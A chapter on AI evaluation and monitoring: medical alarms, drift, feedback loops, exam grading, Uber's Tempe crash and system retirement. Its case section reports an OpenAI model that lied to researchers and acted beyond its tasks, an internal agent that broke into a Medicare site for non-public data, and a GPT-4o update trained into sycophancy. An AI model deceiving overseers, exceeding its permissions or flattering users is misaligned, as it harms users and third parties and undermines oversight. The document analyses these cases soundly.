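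The main endpoint of the trial of AI-supported screen reading was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. On the day of the screening, a woman whose cancer the radiologists missed looks the same in the records as a healthy woman, so the researchers had to wait for symptoms or another test to reveal the difference. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the trial had passed its safety check and would assess the main endpoint after two years of follow-up.

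In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial had set a *non-inferiority margin* of 20%, meaning that the researchers had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. AI-supported screening passed because the upper limit of the interval, 1.18, is below 1.20. It would have failed with a margin of 15%, so it matters that the team chose the margin in advance. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

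The sensitivity of screening also had to wait for the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts these at 82 with AI and 93 without, so

sensitivity with AI = 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%,

sensitivity without AI = 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%.

This difference was statistically significant, but finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338/431). The interval cancer rate does not have this problem, because finding a harmless tumour does not lower it.

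Gommers and colleagues also report that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). This is encouraging because such cancers are more dangerous, but the trial was not designed to test these differences. On the evidence so far, AI-supported screening saves radiologists much work and probably does not miss more of the dangerous cancers than the standard method does. This answer took nearly five years from the first enrolment. In that time a provider may well update its program, sometimes under a plan that a regulator approved in advance.

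### Drift

Even a system that has passed a good trial may get worse later. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes drift in terms of an *acceptance region*, the set of all systems that meet every threshold in a specification. If *c* is the system and *A*(*S*) is the acceptance region for specification *S*, the aim is that

*c*ₜ ∈ *A*(*S*ₜ) at every time *t*.

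An unchanged system can fall outside this region over time. The specification also has a time subscript, because its test data and thresholds must change as the world does. If the hospital retested its alarm on the original test records every year, it would get the same score however much its patients had changed.

The hospital can detect some drift immediately, by checking each week whether its patients are getting older or whether a laboratory has started to report a result in different units. To find out whether the same vital signs now lead to a different outcome, it has to wait for the outcomes. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUROC for each week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. Their study did not cover a winter, when hospitals see more respiratory infections, and it was too short to show a change over several years.

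Staff in that study never saw the scores, so the model could not affect the outcomes. Once staff act on a system's output, its measured performance may fall because conditions have changed or because staff are preventing the outcomes it predicts.

### Outcomes that the alarm changes

Suppose the hospital first runs its ward alarm silently for a month. The alarm would have sounded for 200 patients, of whom 100 later went to intensive care, and it missed 25 others who also went. The next month, 225 similar patients arrive and the alarm is live. It warns nurses about 100 patients heading for intensive care, and early treatment prevents 60 of the transfers. In the log, those 60 correct and useful warnings look like additional false alarms.

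| | Silent month | Live month |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a transfer | 100 | 40 |
| Alarms not followed by a transfer | 100 | 160 |
| Transfers without an alarm | 25 | 25 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80% (100/125) | 62% (40/65) |
| Share of alarms recorded as correct | 50% | 20% |

If the acceptance threshold were 75%, the hospital would switch off an alarm that had just kept 60 people out of intensive care. The alarm's recorded sensitivity falls as treatment prevents more transfers, and it would be zero if nurses prevented all 100.

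Drift-monitoring software would probably raise a warning, because the same vital signs now lead to fewer transfers. The hospital can look for the cause by checking patients whom the alarm did not affect. In this example, transfers among patients without an alarm stayed at 25. If the hospital had opened a new unit for moderately ill patients, transfers would probably have fallen among these patients too, and on wards without the alarm. Logging what nurses did after each page also helps. If transfers fell only where nurses responded quickly, treatment is the likelier explanation.

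An alert can also prompt the tests and treatment that make it count as correct. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, a case counted as sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ failure, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient's organs are failing because of heart disease, and an alert leads the doctor to order a culture and the antibiotics as a precaution, the patient meets the definition and the false alarm is recorded as a success. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates may have been inflated in the same way.

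Changes in diagnosis can make a useless alert seem to save lives. If 20 of a hospital's 100 recorded sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If an alert then leads doctors to diagnose 50 milder cases they would have overlooked, and one of those patients dies, the rate falls to 14% (21/150), although nobody's health has improved. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study of the first Epic model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts.

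### Selective labels and self-fulfilling predictions

In a *selective labels* problem, people's decisions determine which cases get a recorded outcome. The coeliac project in the previous section had this problem before release, because doctors had tested only patients who seemed ill. After release, the system can influence who gets tested.

For example, suppose that 50 patients have sepsis and an alert flags 30 of them. Doctors test everyone it flags and find all 30. Of the other 20, they suspect sepsis in only ten and test those. The records then show 40 cases of sepsis, so the alert appears to have caught 75% (30/40) when it caught 60% (30/50). If doctors come to trust the alert and test fewer of the patients it doesn't flag, its recorded sensitivity will rise towards 100% while more patients go untreated. Wong, Currey and colleagues list a similar limitation, because their labels left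 out anyone with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics.

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into two equal groups by their risk of death. When doctors give everyone an exhausting treatment, 50 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die, and the AUROC is 0.66. The doctors then start using the model and stop treating the high-risk group because they think treatment would be futile. Now 80 of the high-risk patients die. Using the model has led to 30 more deaths, but its AUROC has risen to 0.80 because the two groups' death rates now differ more.

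*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment. It also proves that a model is useless for making decisions if it is well *calibrated* both before and after deployment, meaning that its predicted risks match the actual risks. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 40% had the bad outcome before doctors saw the scores and 40% still do afterwards. Acting on the scores has then not helped these patients on average. A useful alarm should overestimate the risk once nurses start to act on it, so a hospital that required its alarm to stay calibrated would rule out the useful ones.

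### Withheld alerts and staggered rollouts

To learn what an alarm does after release, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. A silent trial before launch gives a baseline that the alarm hasn't affected, as in the studies by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues. Silent trials are harder to arrange once staff rely on a system. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

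A hospital can instead withhold a small share of alerts at random. In the ward example, the alarm sounds for 200 patients a month. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, 20 patients would be affected. About ten of them would go to intensive care, compared with four of every 20 whose nurses got the page. The difference measures the benefit of the alarm, but it also means that about six patients would become seriously ill when a page could have prevented it. Twenty patients are also too few for a precise estimate. To estimate the alarm's true share of correct warnings to within ten percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 100 alerts, which would lead to about 30 preventable transfers.

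Whether it is acceptable to withhold alerts from some patients in a trial depends mainly on how uncertain the alarm's benefit is. There was a strong case for a trial of a system like the first Epic model, which missed two-thirds of cases and whose alerts were usually false. Patients without an alert would still have received ordinary care, and those with one might have received antibiotics they did not need. Withholding alerts would be much harder to justify if the alarm had already prevented 60 transfers in a month. The hospital could reduce the risk to patients by withholding alerts only for scores just above the cut-off, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about the sickest patients.

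Researchers have compared sepsis alerts with standard care in randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which the alerts also went to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The control patients would probably have done better with the alerts, but nobody could have been sure of that before the trial. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's message together, so it cannot show how much the prediction contributed.

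In a *staggered rollout*, every ward eventually gets the alarm, but at different times, in random order. The hospital compares wards that have it with wards still waiting in the same month, so a winter rise in infections affects both groups. Many people find this fairer than withholding alerts from individual patients, though patients on the last wards still have to wait. The comparison is less exact, because wards treat different illnesses and nurses who move between them may bring new habits with them. If the alarm proves harmful, the hospital can stop the rollout before it reaches the remaining wards.

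The hospital should also choose an outcome that the alarm cannot easily change except by helping or harming patients. Deaths within 30 days among all patients on the ward are a better measure than deaths among patients diagnosed with sepsis, because an alert can change who gets the diagnosis. Deaths are fairly rare, however, so comparing them requires many more patients than comparing transfers or antibiotic orders.

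## Investigations of failures before and after release

An investigation of a single failure can show what a team wanted, what it tested and who had doubts before anything went wrong, although it cannot compare outcomes for thousands of patients as the hospital studies did. Three of the five failures below happened before release and two happened after it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI did not release

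In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release a language model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Its biggest improvement was supposed to be in doing tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). If a company measures this by the share of long tasks that a model finishes alone, a model that exceeds its permissions and hides the fact may score better than one that stops to ask. The company therefore also needs to test how the model behaves while it works. OpenAI ran *alignment tests*, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

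Gangwar, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account from the New York Times. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. No one outside the company is known to have been harmed. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

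The case shows that a safety threshold can stop a release just weeks before the planned date. But outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far short the model fell. One failed model is also too little evidence to estimate how many faulty models would pass the same tests, just as one correct page from the hospital alarm is too little to estimate its sensitivity.

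### The agent that entered a Medicare portal

Three months earlier, an OpenAI test had affected people outside the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States (19 June in Australia).

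If the score for a research task depends only on the final answer, a figure from a private file counts as much as one from a public file. To tell them apart, someone has to check how the agent got the figure. OpenAI checked this in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded the incident by 11 August (12 August in Australia), 54 days after it happened.

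OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The known harm was therefore to the agency, which lost control of non-public files and had to investigate and repair its systems. The incident might also have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

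On 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, 83 of them before OpenAI sent anything and nine after its email.

Albanese made the incident public later that month and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI then apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, The Queenslander reported in *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

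The government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but held back the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also said it would set up an AI safety regulator, as The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

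The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, but calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticises the government, whose agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks that did not suit an intrusion by an AI agent nobody had told to break in. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. The review expects more such incidents and recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report them within a fixed time.

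### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit was developing software to drive a modified Volvo on selected public roads, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays a report that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. According to the same report, cautious software brakes more often when it doesn't need to, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

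The fullest account of the collision is the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents, and Uber gave it the car's data and video.

By March 2018 Uber's cars had driven one 11.2-mile loop through Tempe about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without a death would rule out only a rate above about one death in 17,000 trips. The trips also tested the software and its human operator together, since the operator could correct the software's mistakes. Few people walked along the part of the loop where the crash happened. When the city counted them for a day, it found 66, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators met such people during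 tests and trained for them with motorised dummies, but Uber had not designed the software to expect them.

Late on 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
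| 5.6 | A vehicle | Kept going, as she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Made the same predictions |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking |
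| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

The one-second pause near the end of the table was deliberate. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and also limited how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber told the investigators that it had added the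 pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.

Under this rule, hitting someone more slowly counted as no improvement. The car travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance, it would have slowed from 43 mph to about 18 mph (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second). It hit her at 39 mph. The 18 mph figure is a best case, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

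Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

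The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had weakened this safeguard too. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In less than a year, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rules. There was no sign that they had checked this operator's videos. A few months before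 the crash, she had received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

People are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Uber's software left the hardest emergencies to the operator without warning, so a lone operator on a familiar loop was a weak safeguard.

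The NTSB, whose job is to prevent accidents rather than assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision and its failure to deal with operators' inattention as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car. It had removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's braking on, and changed the software to keep a record of an object's movements and to allow for people crossing anywhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

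In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This suggests that the failure to interpret her movement mattered more than the pause, which began only 1.2 seconds before impact. But both came from choices about which situations the software should handle and which mistakes it should avoid.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

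In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or helpful.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the results depend on how they are weighted. For the update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest answer gets ten points from the main reward and five from users, while a flattering answer gets eight from each. If user ratings count for half, the honest answer wins by 12.5 to 12. If they count in full, the flattering answer wins by 16 to 15, although the honest answer still scores higher on the main reward. OpenAI's early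 assessment was that the update had weakened its main reward signal in a similar way. Other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may also have contributed.

Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also tried the model, and a small number of users received the new version in an *A/B test*, a trial that compares how people respond to two versions. Results from the automatic tests were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles discouraged it.

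The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up would probably do well on the first two. The hospital's held-back test records had the same weakness.

Some of the staff who tried the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against good quantitative results. It relied on the results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

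OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The update put ChatGPT's users at risk, particularly those seeking personal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could affect mental health and encourage emotional dependence, but it did not count how many people the update had harmed. An article about people who had "spiralled" after asking a chatbot questions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examines the episode. Such a case would be hard to attribute to an update that was available for only a few days, especially if the person had also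 used other versions.

In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra the following year was consistent with that promise, though the promise may not have been the reason.

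### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of COVID-19. Students were to receive the grades they would most likely have earned, which nobody could observe. The government also wanted the distribution of grades to be similar to other years, so that students that year would not be at a general disadvantage. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes the resulting system in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

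For each subject, teachers estimated every student's grade and ranked the students. The estimates were generous. At A level, the exams students usually take before university, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others.

Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to predict how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, based on the school's past results and adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then gave students those grades in the order teachers had ranked them. If the model predicted two As and no A* for a class, the top two students got As, however good the best student was. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, the model relied more on the teachers' estimates, so a student's grade could depend on the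 size of the class.

Ofqual tried several models on earlier results and chose the most accurate one that did not systematically disadvantage groups protected by equality law. In a test on 2019 data, the chosen model's grades were within one grade of the real result for at least 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A grade that was one too low counted as accurate under this measure, even though a university place can depend on one grade.

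The test also left out an important source of error, the teachers' rankings of their students. *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* points out that teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the students' actual exam results instead. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted each school's mix of grades when the ranking was already correct.

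| Student | Real exam grade | Model's grade with the correct ranking | Model's grade if the teacher ranks Dan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | A | B |
| Ben | B | B | C |
| Cat | B | C | C |
| Dan | C | C | A |
| Eve | D | D | D |

Four of the five students get exactly the right grade when the teacher ranks them correctly, but only Eve does when the teacher mistakenly puts Dan first. Both rankings produce one A, one B, two Cs and one D, so a measure of how well the model preserves the usual grade distribution would give both results the same score.

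The system did fairly well by its own measure. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, much less than under the teachers' estimates. But it probably harmed individual students who would have done better than their school's record predicted, and nobody can identify them all. Ofqual itself wrote "We will never know" about students who thought they would have done better in an exam.

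People had warned of this risk before the results came out. In an email published by Schools Week (2021), someone complained that the model would judge students on their school's past results instead of their own merit, and would penalise schools that were improving. Ofqual replied to such concerns with group averages and found no evidence of bias. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the model had changed teachers' grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer students. The changes were larger for richer students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. These averages are reasonable evidence against the claim that the model was harder on poorer students as a group, but they don't show whether it was fair to an excellent student at a school that had never had an A*.

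Students discovered the problem when they received their A-level results in August 2020. After protests, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade, a change reflected in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). A school's past results no longer limited its students' grades, but the government also accepted the generous estimates that the model was meant to correct.

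The teachers' grades may have had a similar fault. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that students' earlier exam results predicted the teachers' grades slightly better than they had predicted real exam grades in previous years. Teachers may have relied too much on a student's record, or their grades may just have left out the effect of a good or bad exam day.

### Harm before and after release

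| Case | What the tests or targets left out | Who noticed, and when | Harm outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, but the alignment tests caught the fault | OpenAI, before release | None known |
| Medicare agent | Unknown | OpenAI, within 54 days | A government agency lost control of non-public files |
| Uber's test car | People crossing away from crosswalks | Everyone involved, at once | One death |
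| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | OpenAI, within about two days of full release | Flattery and bad advice to users |
| Exam model | Mistakes in teachers' rankings | Students, on results day | Some students probably got grades that were too low |

The worst harm in these cases came from a system that Uber had not released. Tests before release can take place on public roads or connect to other people's computers, and the people affected may not know about the test. In July 2026, an incident during testing also harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

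How much a test can affect people and organizations outside the company is therefore a better guide to the danger than whether the system is on sale. GPT-4o's users could at least report bad answers or stop using ChatGPT. Herzberg had no dealings with Uber, and Services Australia did not know the agent was there, so it could not have complained.

Faults were discovered quickly when someone could see the harm and report it. The Medicare intrusion took much longer to discover because the people affected had not noticed it and OpenAI had to search its own records. GPT-4o's flattery was very obvious, but a milder version might have lasted for months because users who enjoy being flattered may not complain.

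A poor choice of measure explains some of these failures better than others. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, since OpenAI rewarded user approval and then relied partly on user approval to decide whether the update was good enough. In the exam case, the government chose to preserve past distributions, and the model did so as designed. Uber's concern about false alarms clearly influenced its braking rule, but the crash also depended on an inattentive operator and on software that failed to recognise a pedestrian. The Medicare case is weaker evidence, because an agent might enter a private system under many different scoring rules. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial counterexample, because a separate measure of behaviour worked as intended.

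### How common such failures are

Five cases cannot show how often AI systems fail, because people investigate and report on failures that are serious, visible or embarrassing. A developer that fixes a faulty model may never tell anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra became known only because journalists learned of a cancelled release and OpenAI confirmed it.

Even a company's own count is difficult to turn into a rate. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Dividing 19 by billions of runs would give a tiny number, but many of those runs may have given the agent no way to affect anyone outside. The count also depends on what the company looked for and which cases it chose to publish. To estimate a useful rate, researchers would need to know how many runs gave an agent the ability to reach outside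 systems, and to check a random sample of those runs thoroughly.

Case reports can also make warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right to have doubts about GPT-4o, but testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out well. To judge how much weight a vague doubt deserves, someone would have to record every tester's opinion before each release and compare it with what happened later.

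Investigators of a single event also cannot measure how much each cause contributed. In Tempe, an attentive operator, Volvo's braking or better software might each have prevented the death, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. The evidence about these alternatives comes partly from simulations by Volvo and Uber, which both had an interest in the result.

Early accounts may also change. In May 2018 Streetsblog LA wrote that the NTSB's report absolved the operator. She had told investigators that she was looking at the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not used it then. After examining records from her phone's video service, the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause in its final report. OpenAI published its explanation of the GPT-4o update within a week of withdrawing it, and no independent body with comparable access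 to the company's data has tested that explanation.

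## Records of abandoned and retired systems

Uber repaired its software after the Tempe crash and continued testing it. Other owners abandon their systems, sometimes before anyone has used them and sometimes after years of service. Records of these decisions show that people tend to stop late and leave much in place.

### What retirement involves

If the hospital retires its ward alarm, switching off the pager is easy, but the rest of the work depends on what earlier teams measured and which records they kept.

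| Step | What the hospital does | What it needs from earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decides that the alarm is no longer good enough or costs too much | A metric that still tracks deterioration, and a minimum value for it |
| Notice | Tells nurses, and anyone whose software reads the score, when it will stop | A list of the people and programs that rely on the alarm |
| Replacement | Brings in another alarm or more frequent rounds by nurses | Figures on how the ward did without the alarm |
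| Disposal | Deletes patient data and copies of the model that it has no reason to keep | A record of where the copies are |
| Records for later claims | Stores evidence for a complaint or inquiry | The model version, the cut-off, patients' readings and scores, and the test report |

The last two steps can conflict. If a patient complains three years later that nobody came, an investigator will need that patient's hourly readings, because the model cannot reproduce a score without them. But any patient records the hospital keeps could leak. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats NIST's advice to consider data retention and leaks after decommissioning, along with dependencies between systems and users' "emotional entanglement". It adds that developers cannot fully retire a model once they have published its weights (the numbers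 it learned in training), because other people can go on using them.

*AI Debris* (2026) argues that institutions should treat decommissioning as a formal responsibility because they still face risks after taking a system offline. Much of the preparation has to happen before a system is retired. In the lifecycle that *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) proposes for factories, teams track versions throughout and write standard descriptions of each dataset, model and deployment. These descriptions would provide most of the inventory a team needs for retirement.

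### Stopping rules

A *stopping rule* specifies in advance which result will make a team end a project or withdraw a system. It can use only what the team measures, so a poor metric chosen at the design stage can also lead to a bad decision about retirement. For example, a rule based on recorded transfers would have retired the live alarm described earlier because it was working well.

A rule based on clinicians' reading of patient charts would be better, but chance variation could still trigger it. Suppose clinicians identify 50 patients a month who deteriorated, and the hospital promises to withdraw the alarm if it catches fewer than 75% of them in any month. An alarm with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail in about 19% of months and would have a 92% chance of failing at least once in a year. If the hospital instead made one decision on the year's 600 cases, the alarm's chance of failing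 would be about 0.1%, but a broken alarm could run for a year before anyone withdrew it.

The hospital could investigate the alarm after any month in which its measured sensitivity falls below 75%, and shut it down immediately if sensitivity falls below 60%. The good alarm would fall below 60% in about three months in 10,000. An alarm whose true sensitivity had dropped to 50% would fall below 60% in about 90% of months.

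### Projects that developers gave up

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, for real decisions to stop building or using an AI system. The database had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 143 of these, the description of the owner's response included a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". Chappidi and Singh excluded 52 because they did not involve an AI system or the owner had not abandoned it. That left 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them (85%) after deployment.

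The researchers also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Only one of the 12 had reached deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database but only three of the 17 in the survey. A lack of money, time, computing power or expertise contributed to four of the database cases and nine of the survey cases.

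The database relies on public reports, and journalists seldom hear about a project that a team drops after a few weeks. Suppose developers abandon 1,000 systems, 900 before deployment and 100 after. If the database includes 1% of the early cases and half of the late ones, it will contain nine early and 50 late cases. About 85% of its cases (50/59) will come from after deployment, although the true share is 10%. The real reporting rates are unknown, so nobody can work backwards from the 85% to the true share. The survey cannot supply the true share either, because it was small and recruited volunteers through professional networks.

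Public statements may also omit some of the reasons for retiring a system. Critics said that Alpaca, a Stanford language model, could spread misinformation. When Stanford took it offline, its spokesperson's statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

In two of the cases, one from each source, the organisation could not measure its target variable. One was a project to identify high-risk labour operations on fishing vessels. The practitioner reported that reliable labels were hard to get, and suggested using news reports or a list of vessels involved in illegal fishing as a proxy. Either proxy would include only vessels that somebody had caught, and illegal fishing is not the same as risky labour practices. The team stopped while still turning the problem into a prediction task. It had also received advice not to build the system, so the difficulty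 of measuring the target may not have been the only reason.

The other was an algorithm to predict criminality, which its developers abandoned only after building it. No record measures criminality directly, since arrests and convictions also depend on whom the police investigate. The developers could have recognised this problem before training the algorithm.

Other teams also carried on despite early signs of trouble. Four of the surveyed practitioners had difficulty getting reliable labels, but two of their projects continued until the team was training or evaluating a model. Four of the 12 abandoned projects had undefined success or evaluation criteria. One was a chatbot to help people apply for public assistance, the only project in the survey that reached deployment before its owners abandoned it.

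Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system or stop. One respondent had warned a client that a program for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". An agreed limit on the share of invented details would have given the respondent a stronger case than a general warning.

A team could require a set of confirmed cases before anyone trains a model. Applied strictly, this rule might have ended the pet-disease project described earlier, whose labelling rules were revised many times. A better rule might end a project if, after a fixed number of attempts, its labels still disagree with specialists' judgments on a sample of cases.

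### Campaigns to withdraw an algorithm

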